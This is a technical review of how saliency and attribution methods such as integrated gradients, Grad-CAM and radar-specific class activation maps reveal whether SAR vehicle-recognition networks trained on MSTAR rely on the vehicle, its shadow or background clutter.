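# Saliency and attribution analyses of which image regions SAR recognition networks use

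## Radar image chips and what can give a vehicle's class away

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground with microwaves instead of light. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it flies and records the echoes, and a computer combines echoes from a long stretch of the flight path as if a single, very long antenna had received them. The resulting images show fine detail from a great distance, at night and through cloud. For several decades, engineers have tried to get computers to identify the vehicles in these images, a task called automatic target recognition.

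Neural networks now do most of this work. On the standard public test, a set of radar images of military vehicles that the United States recorded in the 1990s, they classify about 99% of the vehicles correctly. This figure does not show which parts of the image the networks use. A network might recognise a tank from the radar energy it reflects or from the shadow behind it. It might also rely on the patch of grass where the tank stood on the day of the flight, which would not help it recognise tanks anywhere else. Researchers use saliency and attribution analyses to distinguish these cases. Many of the methods produce an attribution map, an image that gives each pixel or region a score for its influence on the network's output. Others hide part of the input and record how the output changes.

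### What a radar image of a vehicle contains

Recognition networks usually receive a chip, a small radar image cut out around one vehicle, often 128 by 128 pixels. Brighter pixels mean stronger echoes. The vehicle's smooth metal reflects most of the microwaves away from the radar, but corners and flat plates that face the radar reflect them back and produce bright spots. The target returns, the pixels that hold radar energy reflected by the vehicle, therefore form a cluster of points and short lines that looks little like a vehicle.

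Engineers call the sources of these bright spots scattering centres. In the usual model, which Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, set out, the echo at radar frequency f and viewing angle φ is a sum over all the scattering centres on the vehicle:

E(f, φ) = Σᵢ Eᵢ(f, φ; θᵢ)

Here θᵢ stands for the strength, position and shape of centre i. A three-sided corner has zero length in the model and appears as a point. A two-sided corner, such as the angle between a hull and the ground, has a length and can appear as a line. Because the terms depend on φ, some spots fade and others brighten as the vehicle turns. Corners keep a strong return over a wide range of angles, according to *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, 2021), and the side facing the radar is generally the brightest.

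Raised parts of a vehicle appear too near the radar in the image, an effect called layover. A radar places each echo by its travel time, and an airborne radar is closer to the top of a turret than to the ground right below it, so the echo from the top arrives earlier. At a depression angle δ (the angle between the horizontal and the radar's line of sight), a point at height h shifts toward the radar by h × tan δ along the ground. For a point 2.5 metres up, that is 0.8 metres at 17 degrees and 4.3 metres at 60 degrees. Trees and walls shift in the same way, so one behind a vehicle can overlap it in the image.

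Some of the radar energy bounces between the vehicle and the ground before it returns. These multipath echoes arrive later because they travel farther, so they appear farther from the radar than the surface that produced them, sometimes outside the vehicle's outline. Belloni and colleagues point out that multipath in the background can contain information about the height of the reflecting parts. A network that uses the pixels next to a tank may therefore still be using information about the tank.

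The radar shadow is the dark area behind the vehicle that the radar beam does not reach. On flat ground its length is h / tan δ, where h is the vehicle's height and δ is the radar's depression angle. A 2.5-metre vehicle casts a shadow about 8.2 metres long at 17 degrees but only 1.4 metres long at 60 degrees. Anyone who knows the angle can calculate the vehicle's height from the shadow's length, and the edge of the shadow follows the vehicle's silhouette. Shadow is therefore evidence about the vehicle itself, at least at shallow angles, where the shadow is long enough.

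The rest of the chip is clutter, the radar returns from the ground and vegetation around the vehicle. Clutter has a grain called speckle. Each pixel covers many stems and stones, whose echoes reinforce or cancel one another depending on tiny differences in distance, so neighbouring pixels of an even meadow vary in brightness more or less at random. However, the meadow's average brightness and coarser texture are not random.

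Clutter can reveal a vehicle's class if a dataset records each class on its own patch of ground, although it should carry no such information, since a tank or a truck can park on any field. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes that even flat grassland scatters radar differently depending on the height, sparseness and water content of the vegetation. If the test images show the same patches of ground as the training images, a network can identify the class from the ground alone. This is a background shortcut, meaning that the network uses clutter that happens to go with a class in one dataset and may not do so elsewhere. The brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground can also differ from class to class.

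### MSTAR and the warnings of 2004 and 2005

The dataset behind the 99% figure is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. Its ten classes are two tanks (T62 and T72), four armoured carriers (BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60 and BTR70), the 2S1 self-propelled gun, the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun, the D7 bulldozer and the ZIL131 truck. The radar operated in X-band, at a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, with a resolution of 30 centimetres. In the standard test, networks train on 3,671 chips taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees, then classify the vehicles in 3,203 chips taken at 15 degrees.

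The two-degree difference is small, and almost nothing else differs between the two sets. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that they show exactly the same vehicles in the same configuration, from nearly the same compass directions and at the same positions in the environment. According to the serial numbers that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list, MSTAR's standard sets contain three individual BMP2s and three T72s, but only one physical vehicle for each of the other eight classes. This seems to make the problem worse, because identifying the class of a chip from those eight is very close to identifying the piece of ground it shows.

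Radar researchers knew that background clutter could give away a vehicle's class long before deep networks took over the field. Shaya (2026) recounts in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005 showed that several recognition methods scored highly by exploiting the clutter that MSTAR's training and test chips share. They warned against extrapolating from MSTAR results to real conditions.

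Researchers kept using MSTAR despite these warnings. In 2020 Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf listed background correlation first among its deficiencies, noting that methods can score well even when the target is absent from the scene. They also found that the obvious remedy, cropping more tightly around the vehicle, had made results hard to compare, because researchers crop to different sizes and some ground usually remains in the image. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the studies in the field still relied on MSTAR.

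Besides the vehicle chips, MSTAR includes 100 images of ground without targets, each 1,700 by 1,400 pixels. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes using these images together with vehicle chips to test how strongly clutter affects a network.

### Newer datasets

Three later datasets differ from MSTAR mainly in what surrounds the vehicle.

| Dataset | Vehicles | Resolution | Depression angles | Ground |
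|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 10 military classes | 30 cm | 17° for training, 15° for testing | Grass, with the vehicles at the same positions in both sets |
| MGTD | 3 military scale models | about 3 cm | 21.8–23.4° for training, 17.5–20.3° for testing | Laboratory, with different backgrounds in the two sets |
| SAMPLE | 10 military classes | 30 cm | Matched to the MSTAR flights | Real ground in measured chips, simulated ground in synthetic ones |
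| ATRNet-STAR | 40 civilian types | 12–15 cm | 15°, 30°, 45° and 60° | City, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil |

In *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) say they created the Military Ground Target Dataset (MGTD) at Cranfield University in England because some methods had classified MSTAR chips well with the targets hidden. They placed models of a T64, a T72 and a BMP1 on a turntable in front of a radar and changed the laboratory background between the training and test images. Changing the background removes the easiest way to infer a target's class from it. The models make the images considerably less realistic, because they are mostly plastic, with metal only in the tracks, and reflect radar less clearly than real vehicles.

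SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment) pairs real chips from the MSTAR collection with simulated chips of the same vehicles. Its makers adjusted the 3D computer models by hand until doors, hatches and equipment matched photographs from the original flights, since even small parts change the echo at a 3-centimetre wavelength. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, the simulation assumes a flat, rough surface with nothing on it, while real ground has rocks, plants, slopes and varying soil. The dataset's makers expect that ignoring the background will help a network carry over from synthetic to measured chips. A network trained only on the synthetic chips does much worse on the measured ones, but the vehicles' echoes differ between the two sets as well as the clutter. The public chips cover only part of the circle around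 each vehicle, from 10 to 80 degrees.

ATRNet-STAR is by far the largest of the four. Liu and colleagues flew a drone over 40 types of cars, buses, trucks and special vehicles and recorded them in two radar bands and four polarisations. They randomly shifted the vehicles away from the centre of the chip. They say they aimed to replace MSTAR, which they criticise for its clean single scene and its "pseudo-correlation between target and background". Shaya notes that their reported total of 194,324 images counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The public release has 97,375 chips in the coordinates that Shaya used.

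Imaging vehicles in several scenes does not by itself stop a network from using the background as a shortcut. The main 40-class test in ATRNet-STAR splits the chips at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so the test vehicles appear in scenes that are also in the training set. In a separate, stricter test, the network is trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested on the factory, the city and the woodland. There, buildings and trees block part of the beam or overlay the vehicle with their own echoes, and the shadow is less distinct than in MSTAR, which makes it harder to tell which pixels belong to the vehicle.

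### Drawing the line between target, shadow and clutter

Any claim about how much a network relies on clutter depends on which pixels count as clutter. For MSTAR, most researchers use SARbake, a public set of masks that label every pixel of a chip as target, shadow or clutter. The masks were made from 3D models of the vehicles, not drawn on the radar images. Each model was rotated to match the angle from which the radar viewed the real vehicle, then projected into the image. Pixels the model covers are labeled target, ground it hides from the beam is labeled shadow, and the rest is labeled clutter.

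This gives consistent labels for thousands of chips where a person would struggle to find an edge. However, the labels describe where the vehicle should be, and Li and colleagues caution that some do not completely match the image. Multipath makes the match worse in principle, because a late echo can fall outside even a perfect outline. If a rim of vehicle energy is labeled as clutter, a method that uses these masks will attribute information from the vehicle to the clutter. The size of this effect on MSTAR seems to be an open question.

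The need for masks also limits which test data researchers can analyse this way. Belloni and colleagues had SARbake masks for MSTAR's standard test but none for its harder variants or for MGTD. ATRNet-STAR provides rectangular boxes around the vehicles instead of outlines. Shaya uses squares centred on the vehicle for both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR. A wide square contains nearly all the stray vehicle energy, so the area outside it can more safely be treated as clutter. But the square also contains shadow and nearby ground, so such an experiment cannot isolate the role of shadow.

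### Four senses of "using" a region

The statement "the network uses the clutter" can mean four things. The 2S1 gun is a convenient example because Belloni and colleagues trained a network on full MSTAR chips and then blackened different regions of the test chips, class by class.

A network is sensitive to a region if small changes there move its score. For example, it is sensitive to the clutter if dimming the grass around a 2S1 by a few per cent changes its score for "2S1". A region is necessary if the trained network fails without it. When Belloni and colleagues blackened all the clutter, the share of 2S1 chips that the network named correctly fell from 97% to 4%. The clutter was therefore necessary in this sense, though part of the failure may have come from the black surround, which did not appear in the training data.

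The reverse test, for sufficiency, measures whether the trained network can recognize a vehicle from the region alone. The network correctly identified 8% of the 2S1 chips from the clutter alone, 3% from the target returns alone, and 97% from the two together, so it needed both for this class. By contrast, it still identified 99% of the ZSU-23/4 chips correctly with the clutter blacked out.

The availability of class information in an image region depends more on the data than on any one network. To measure it, researchers train a new network on that region alone. If the new network can recognize the class, the region holds information about it, whether or not the original network used that information. The usual method is a retrained control, a network trained and tested with one region removed.

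A region can contain information about a vehicle's class that a network doesn't need. Shaya split MSTAR chips into a 64-by-64-pixel square around the vehicle and the ground outside it, then trained separate networks of a recent design, ConvNeXt, on each part. Networks trained on only the inside of the square reached 98.5% accuracy, against 99.1% for full chips, so they did almost as well without the outer ground. Networks trained on the outer ground alone still reached about 75%, where guessing gives 10%. These results don't show which region a network uses after training on full chips. It could learn to use either region or both, and the collapse on the 2S1 suggests that the network of Belloni and colleagues had learned to use both.

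## Gradient maps and class activation maps

Belloni and colleagues blackened whole regions of the 2S1 chips to find out which regions their network needed. Gradient methods leave the chip intact and instead calculate the exact derivatives of the network's score, then turn them into an attribution map.

Radar researchers adopted these methods from work on photographs. Lewis, Scarnati and Parke (2020) trained networks on synthetic radar images and tried several kinds of map on them to learn whether the networks used relevant information such as the target's shape. Melzer, Severa and Vineyard, in *Exploring SAR ATR with Neural Networks*, also applied several kinds, arguing that benchmark accuracy alone doesn't justify deploying a network. The formulas behind these maps measure different things, so not every map can be read as a picture of what the network uses.

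### Gradients of the score with respect to the pixels

A classification network turns the pixel values x₁, x₂, … of a chip into one score per class and names the class with the highest score. Let S be the score for one class, say T72. The derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which S rises as pixel i gets brighter while every other pixel stays the same. Software obtains the derivatives for all 16,384 pixels of a 128-by-128 chip in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure, except that it takes derivatives with respect to the network's internal weights. A plain gradient map displays the size of each derivative:

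Gᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Gᵢ measures how sensitive the score is to pixel i. If Gᵢ is 0.1, a change of 0.01 in the pixel moves the score by about 0.001. A high Gᵢ does not imply that the pixel accounts for much of the chip's current score. In their Chinese review *Perspective on Explainable SAR Target Recognition*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) object more generally that gradient methods can locate important features but cannot measure how important each one is.

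A gradient map can be blank on the region that supplies most of a network's score. Suppose a network with two inputs computes its T72 score as S = min(b, 1) + 0.1g, where b is the brightness of one strong corner on the vehicle and g is the brightness of a patch of grass. On a chip with b = 2 and g = 0.5, the score is 1.05, of which the corner supplies 1. Because b is already above 1, a small change in it doesn't affect the score, so its derivative is 0, while the derivative for the grass is 0.1. The gradient map is therefore blank on the vehicle and bright on the grass, although the grass supplies less than 5% of the score. Real networks contain many steps that flatten out in this way, and strong radar returns seem especially likely to reach the flat part.

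Input×Gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, giving xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, this is exactly what each pixel adds. For any other network it is an extrapolation that assumes the slope at the present brightness holds down to zero. In the example, it still assigns the corner zero. The multiplication also makes the map of a radar chip resemble the chip itself. Target returns tend to score high partly because they are bright, and a pixel in radar shadow scores close to zero however steep its gradient.

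Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, replaces the slope at one point with an average slope. The user chooses a reference image x′, whose pixels are the fill values, and the computer moves from x′ to the real chip x in small steps, calculating the gradient at each:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In practice, a sum over a few dozen steps usually approximates the integral. With a black reference image, the corner in the example brightens from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5, and multiplying by the brightness change of 2 gives the corner's full contribution of 1.

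| Method | Corner on the vehicle | Patch of grass |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.1 |
| Input×Gradient | 0 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, black fill value | 1 | 0.05 |

The integrated gradients add up to 1.05, which is the whole score. The values over all pixels always sum to S(x) − S(x′), so a researcher with masks can add up the values inside the target, the shadow and the clutter to get three numbers that account for the entire difference. Positive and negative values can cancel, so a region with a total near zero may still matter a great deal. The result also depends on the fill value, and a black fill gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero.

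Attribution maps of real radar images can be hard to interpret. *High-resolution and reliable automatic target recognition based on photonic ISAR imaging system* (2022) used inverse synthetic aperture radar, in which the target's own motion supplies the different viewing angles. The study applied integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method that passes the score back through the network layer by layer. The two maps were almost the same, and the highlighted pixels largely traced the target's shape and structure. A third method, deep Taylor decomposition, highlighted contours more than surfaces, but all its values are positive, so it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

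The study concluded that the network tells targets apart by their shape. That may be right, but the attribution formulas would tend to produce an outline of the target anyway. The bright pixels of a radar image lie mostly on the target, and integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by its brightness. Relevance propagation in its simplest form reduces to Input×Gradient on common networks, which also multiplies by brightness, so its agreement with integrated gradients is weaker support than it appears. Scrambling the network's weights and recomputing the maps would help show how much of the outline comes from the learned weights.

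Each of these maps explains a single class score S, but the network's prediction depends on how the scores compare. If a bright meadow raised all ten MSTAR scores by the same amount, the gradient map for every class would highlight the meadow even though it had no effect on the prediction. Using the difference between two class scores as S removes this problem.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

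Each layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the previous layer's output and produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids with high values wherever a filter's pattern occurs. The grids get smaller in later layers. Class activation maps use the last and smallest grids, where the patterns are complex enough to help identify the class, so they score cells of a coarse grid instead of single image pixels.

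The original class activation map (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2016, applies to networks that end in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map Aₖ over its Z cells, multiplies each average by a learned weight wₖ for the class, and adds the results:

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵤ,ᵥ Aₖ(u, v)

The order of the two sums makes no difference. Adding over the feature maps first gives one value for each cell (u, v):

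M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u, v)

A class's score is the average of its class activation map, plus a constant in some networks. In a map of 16 cells, a cell with the value 8 contributes 0.5 to the score. *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023) notes that the method produces a separate map for each class because each class has its own weights.

Many networks feed their last feature maps into fully connected layers, which give every cell its own weight, instead of averaging each map. Guo and colleagues point out that CAM requires replacing those layers with the averaging step. The modified network then needs retraining, so the map explains the new network rather than the original.

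Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues in 2017, avoids the modification by using gradients as weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Model Visualization Method for SAR Image Target Classification*, give the weight of feature map k as the average derivative of the score over its cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵤ,ᵥ ∂S/∂Aₖ(u, v)

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds them up and sets negative results to zero:

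L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

If a network ends in global average pooling followed by a linear layer, every derivative ∂S/∂Aₖ(u, v) equals wₖ/Z. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer then gives the original class activation map divided by Z, with negative values set to zero. Each positive value in the map is therefore exactly that cell's contribution to the class score S.

Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong region in networks with fully connected layers, because it averages the gradient over each feature map and loses the gradient's location. For example, a feature map might have two cells, a vehicle cell with value 1 and derivative 2, and a grass cell with value 5 and derivative 0. The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM gives the vehicle 1 and the grass 5. The map is brightest on the grass, even though a small change in the grass cell would not move the score. HiResCAM, a variant, multiplies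 each cell by its own derivative, which gives 2 for the vehicle and 0 for the grass. *Seg-XRes-CAM* (2023) describes HiResCAM as an alternative for image classification when the explanation has to be true to location. Layer-CAM, which Li, Chen and colleagues include in their comparison, also weights every cell separately.

Setting negative values to zero also hides clutter that counts against a class. A patch of grass that lowers the T72 score, for example, disappears from the T72 map. Most software then scales each map so that its highest cell appears in the strongest colour. A chip on which every cell contributes very little can therefore look as red as one with a single decisive cell, so readers cannot use colour to compare the size of contributions between chips.

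### How much ground one cell covers

Many standard networks, including the ResNet family, shrink the width and height of their input 32-fold by the last convolutional layer, so a 128-by-128-pixel chip becomes a 4-by-4 grid. The MSTAR file headers give a pixel spacing of about 0.20 metres, which is finer than the 0.3-metre resolution. The chip is therefore about 26 metres wide, and each grid cell covers about 6.5 by 6.5 metres.

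| Shrinkage | Grid for a 128-pixel chip | Cell in pixels | Cell on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 | 1.6 m |
| 16-fold | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | 3.2 m |
| 32-fold | 4 × 4 | 32 × 32 | 6.5 m |

A tank with a hull 7 metres long and 3.6 metres wide covers about 25 square metres, less than the 42 square metres of a single cell in a 4-by-4 grid. But MSTAR vehicles stand at the centre of the chip, where the four middle cells meet. Each of these cells contains part of the vehicle and a larger area of ground, and those on the far side from the radar also contain shadow. Together the four cover about 170 square metres, of which the tank takes up 15%. The shadow of a vehicle 2.5 metres tall is about 9 metres long at the test angle of 15 degrees, so it can extend into the outer cells.

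The coarse grid is hard to see in published pictures because software enlarges it to the size of the image and smooths the transitions. *O'TRAIN* (2021), a study of a network that classifies astronomical images, shows both an 8-by-8 Grad-CAM map and the same map stretched to the 32-by-32 image. The stretched version has sixteen times as many pixels but no more information. A smooth oval over a tank in a radar paper may likewise be only four equal cells after smoothing.

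A cell's position is also only a rough guide to which pixels affected it. Each layer combines neighbouring cells from the layer before, so the area of the image that can affect one cell grows with each layer. In ResNet-18, a version with 18 layers, this area is 435 pixels across by the last layer, so the entire 128-pixel chip can affect every cell, though pixels near the cell's own position usually count most. A bright cell over the vehicle may therefore carry some information about the grass, and vice versa.

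Earlier layers give finer grids, but *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) reports that the early layers of a ResNet-50 often respond to both target and background. Giving each feature map a single weight, as Grad-CAM does, then fails to suppress the background, and the resulting map does not locate the target. Enlarging the chip to 224 pixels, the input size of many pretrained networks, helps a little, since a 32-fold reduction then leaves a 7 by 7 grid with cells about 3.7 metres across.

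### Two opposite findings on MSTAR

*On the Importance of Visual Explanation and Segmentation for SAR ATR Using Deep Learning* (Heiligers and Huizing, 2018) applied Grad-CAM to a convolutional network that classified 97.6% of MSTAR chips correctly. According to Shaya, the network relied on clutter for 6 of the 10 classes. Heiligers and Huizing also used segmentation masks to isolate parts of the chip, and reached 97.2% accuracy with the target alone and 77.0% with the shadow alone.

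How to interpret these results depends on whether they retrained the network for the masked chips. Shaya lists their work among the methods that reduce background bias by "training on segmented targets", which suggests that they did. The high accuracies also suggest retraining, since accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter from the test chips of a network they had not retrained. If they did retrain, the 97.2% and 77.0% measure how much useful information each region contains. The target returns would then hold almost everything a network needs on this test, and the shadow would hold a good deal.

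Like Shaya's retrained controls, such figures do not show which image regions a network trained on full chips uses. Of the study's results, only the Grad-CAM maps give direct evidence about the original network.

Part of the 77.0% could also come from the mask's outline, because a mask that follows the edge of a shadow reveals the vehicle's silhouette even if every pixel inside is black. Shaya avoids this by cutting the same square from every chip. The 97.2% depends on masks that work equally well on training and test images. In *IRASNet*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet on synthetic SAMPLE chips and tested it on measured ones. Accuracy was 93.8% on full chips but 70.1% when they kept only the segmented target and shadow in both sets. They attribute the drop to the segmentation step, which can lose the target or the shadow when the vehicle barely stands out from the ground.

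Guo and colleagues give one example that agrees with Heiligers and Huizing. They trained a simple network of five convolutional modules that correctly classified 99.9% of the MSTAR training chips and 93.8% of the test chips. For one correctly classified T72 chip, their Grad-CAM map extended beyond the target, and they concluded that parts of the background had an important influence on the decision. Each module ends in a pooling step. If each step halves the grid, as is usual, the final grid for a 128-pixel chip is again 4 by 4, which makes some spread into the background unavoidable. Guo and colleagues say that judging whether the decision was reasonable requires knowledge of how radar images form. Elsewhere in the review, they propose fitting the scattering-centre model to the highlighted area, which could help to separate vehicle echoes from grass.

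Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) reached the opposite conclusion, that their network classifies by target information only and that clutter "plays no role in it". They, too, trained a network on MSTAR and drew Grad-CAM maps, and they also used LIME, which hides parts of the chip and fits a simple model to the network's responses, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They contrast their result with earlier work that, in their summary, found classification to rest solely on clutter. This overstates the difference, at least with Heiligers and Huizing, who found reliance on clutter for six classes and not for the other four.

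Even so, the two findings are hard to reconcile if they describe the same kind of network. Several explanations could account for both.

The networks themselves may have differed. Networks trained on the same chips can reach different solutions, and their starting weights have a large effect. Li, Yang and colleagues found that MVGGNet's test accuracy rose from 55% to 98% when it started from weights trained on photographs, and that it overfitted less to clutter. Li, Chen and colleagues saw a smaller gain with VGG-16, an older standard network, which reached 94.1% from random weights and 98.0% from pretrained ones. Accuracy alone would not reveal a difference in clutter use. In Shaya's experiments, ConvNeXt and SARATR-X, a network pretrained on radar images, both scored 99.1% on full MSTAR chips, but SARATR-X reached 79.2% and ConvNeXt 73.3% when trained only on a 16-pixel frame of clutter.

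The crop may have differed. A network cannot use ground outside the crop, and Shaya's frame experiment shows that the outermost ground on an MSTAR chip is informative. Cropping also reduces the number of cells in the Grad-CAM map. If a network shrinks each side of its input 32-fold, a 64-pixel chip produces a map of only 2 by 2 cells, each of which touches the vehicle. Grad-CAM would then almost inevitably highlight the vehicle, whatever part of the image the network used.

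Preprocessing can change how much clutter influences a network. Li, Yang and colleagues report that another network, A-ConvNet, overfit less to clutter after a contrast enhancement that strengthens the target and some clutter points. A logarithmic scale, which many radar researchers use, instead brightens weak clutter relative to the target. Grass with 1% of the amplitude of the brightest return has a pixel value of 0.01 on a linear scale from 0 to 1, but 0.33 on a logarithmic scale that spans 60 decibels.

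The choice of example chips could matter because the reliance varies by class, but it probably cannot explain the whole disagreement. If the network of Panati and colleagues had behaved like that of Heiligers and Huizing, examples from three randomly chosen classes would have had only a 1 in 30 chance of missing all six affected classes. This calculation would not apply to a small set of examples chosen for their clarity.

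Finally, people may describe the same map differently. Suppose the four middle cells of a 4-by-4 map are equally bright and the rest are dark. After smoothing, the brightest part is a patch of about 6.5 by 6.5 metres on top of the tank, and most readers would say the network uses the vehicle. But only about 15% of the map's summed pixel values lies inside the tank's outline, so another reader could report, just as correctly, that most of the map falls on shadow and clutter. A uniform map would put about 4% on the tank. Reporting the share inside a mask next to the share for a uniform map would remove this ambiguity.

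This last explanation rests only on arithmetic, and other researchers' experiments support the explanations based on the network and the preprocessing. The explanations based on the crop and the choice of chips remain guesses for these two studies. A direct comparison would apply one scoring rule to both networks on the same chips, but no one seems to have published one.

Panati and colleagues' use of LIME and SHAP gives their findings some additional support, since neither method depends on the coarse grid of Grad-CAM. SHAP also does not necessarily favour the vehicle. Jang and colleagues applied it to networks they had trained on synthetic and noisy SAMPLE chips, including one trained with an adversarial method meant to make it ignore the difference between synthetic and measured images. On measured chips from five classes, the maps put weight on clutter. This does not contradict the result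 on MSTAR, because the training clutter was simulated, but it shows that a finding from one radar dataset may not carry over to another.

Such maps still cannot establish that the grass "plays no role". Grad-CAM discards negative evidence, and its cells mix vehicle with ground, so a network could make modest use of the grass even if the map highlights none of it. Highlighted grass does not prove that the network uses it either, because the highlighting can come from the averaging of gradients or the size of the cells. The 2025 study of self-matching maps found that Grad-CAM maps of radar images spread too widely, often fail to cover the whole target and sometimes settle on the background. It treats highlighted clutter as a fault in the map, probably due to the way radar images form, whereas Heiligers and Huizing treated it as a fault in the network. The maps alone cannot show which interpretation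 is correct.

Both of the conflicting studies are old for this field, and later work has mostly avoided their disagreement rather than resolving it. Using controls in 2026, Shaya found class information in both the vehicle and the clutter of MSTAR chips, so each group may have described its own network correctly.

### Attention modules and the focus on the vehicle

Some researchers have used Grad-CAM to argue that changing the network fixes the problem. Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, added attention modules to a ResNet-18 and trained it on MSTAR. An attention module is a small component that multiplies the feature maps by weights it calculates, each between 0 and 1, so that some parts count more than others.

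CBAM, the most successful of the three modules tested, works in two steps. First, it takes the average and maximum of each feature map and passes both through a small shared network to get one weight for the whole map. Then it takes the average and maximum across all feature maps at each position and runs a filter over the two grids to get one weight for each position. A weight of 0.1 reduces the values at that position to a tenth. The other two modules, SENet and ECANet, weight only whole feature maps.

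| Network | Accuracy on MSTAR | Accuracy with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.26% | 95.33% |
| with CBAM | 97.66% | 96.63% |
| with SENet | 97.45% | 96.07% |
| with ECANet | 97.30% | 95.53% |

Each figure is an average over three runs. CBAM's gain of 0.40 percentage points amounts to about 10 of the 2,425 test chips, but it is consistent, since the worst run with CBAM beat the best run without it. ECANet's gain is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

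The claim about focus rests on Grad-CAM maps of four sample chips, which Fein-Ashley and colleagues judged by eye. They say the plain ResNet-18 learned from random areas outside the vehicle or from only parts of it. In their reading, the network with any of the attention modules learned from the entire vehicle and "slightly from backscatter", meaning the radar returns of the surroundings, and CBAM used the surroundings least.

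Their plain network got 97.26% right, far more than the roughly 75% that Shaya's much newer networks achieved from the outer ground alone, so it probably used the vehicle more than its maps suggest. Fein-Ashley and colleagues used 128-pixel images, which a standard ResNet-18 reduces to a final grid of 4 by 4 cells. Unless they took the maps from an earlier layer or enlarged the images, the maps were too coarse to distinguish the entire vehicle from part of it.

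CBAM may also change the map more than it changes what the network uses. Grad-CAM adds up feature maps that CBAM has just multiplied by a weight for each position, so lower weights over the grass make the map darker there. But a cell over the vehicle can already contain information about the grass from earlier layers, and darkening the grass cells does not remove it. Position weights cannot fully explain the improved maps, because the maps reportedly also improved with SENet and ECANet, which have no such weights.

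The noise test shows that the network with CBAM is somewhat more robust to small random changes anywhere in the chip. Because the noise covers vehicle and ground equally, the test does not establish whether attention shifts the network's reliance from the clutter to the vehicle. A more direct test would put the test vehicles on different ground and compare how far each network's accuracy falls. If attention does shift that reliance, accuracy should fall less for the network with CBAM.

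## Class activation maps designed for radar images

Several groups of radar researchers think that when Grad-CAM highlights clutter, the fault lies in the map rather than the network. They have designed class activation maps that highlight areas closer to the vehicle. Most of these designs date from 2021 to 2024, and a method from December 2025 builds on the first of them.

### Why maps developed on photographs spread

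In *Self-Matching CAM*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet, an older eight-layer network, to 98.5% accuracy on MSTAR and computed its class activation maps with five existing methods, which differ mainly in how they weight the feature maps. Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Score-CAM highlighted an area larger than the vehicle, while Grad-CAM++ and Ablation-CAM highlighted only part of it.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues give several reasons for designing class activation maps specifically for radar images. Radar images usually have lower resolution than photographs and contain bright interference spots. Their classes also look more alike, with armoured carriers and tanks harder to tell apart than dogs and ships. The object fills over half of many photographs but only a small part of an MSTAR chip.

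The difference in size between tanks and photographed objects probably matters most, because the map's grid is coarse. A standard AlexNet reduces a 100-pixel chip, the size they used, to 5 by 5 cells of about 4 by 4 metres each. An object that filled half a photograph would cover about twelve of the 25 cells, but a tank's area is less than two cells, so its map is bound to spill over its edges. A distant car in a photograph would have the same problem.

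Some of the spread may also be correct. Li, Chen and colleagues point out that the map of a car in a photograph may include the road, and that a radar network may likewise use the background as an aid. Feng, Ji and colleagues, the group behind Self-Matching CAM, seem to expect less of this in radar. Their *Analytical Interpretation of the Gap of CNN's Cognition between SAR and Optical* suggests that a few patches of background can identify an object in a photograph, as waves suggest a whale, but that radar targets typically have a simple background. It is doubtful that networks use the background less on MSTAR, since Shaya's networks reached about 75% accuracy there using only the outer ground.

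### Multiplying the feature maps by the chip

Self-Matching CAM takes the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer and compares them with the chip I pixel by pixel. The feature maps are much smaller than the chip, so the method first brings both to an intermediate size:

1. Shrink the chip to the intermediate size and rescale its values to between 0 and 1, which gives Ĩ.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the same size and rescale it in the same way, which gives Ãₖ.
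3. Multiply each Ãₖ by Ĩ, pixel by pixel (written ∘).
4. Enlarge the products to the size of the chip and add them up with weights αₖ.

H = Σₖ αₖ Up(Ĩ ∘ Ãₖ)

Here Up stands for the enlargement. The weights αₖ can come from any existing method, and Feng, Zhu and colleagues mostly took them from XGrad-CAM. They intended the multiplication to keep information about the target and suppress interference.

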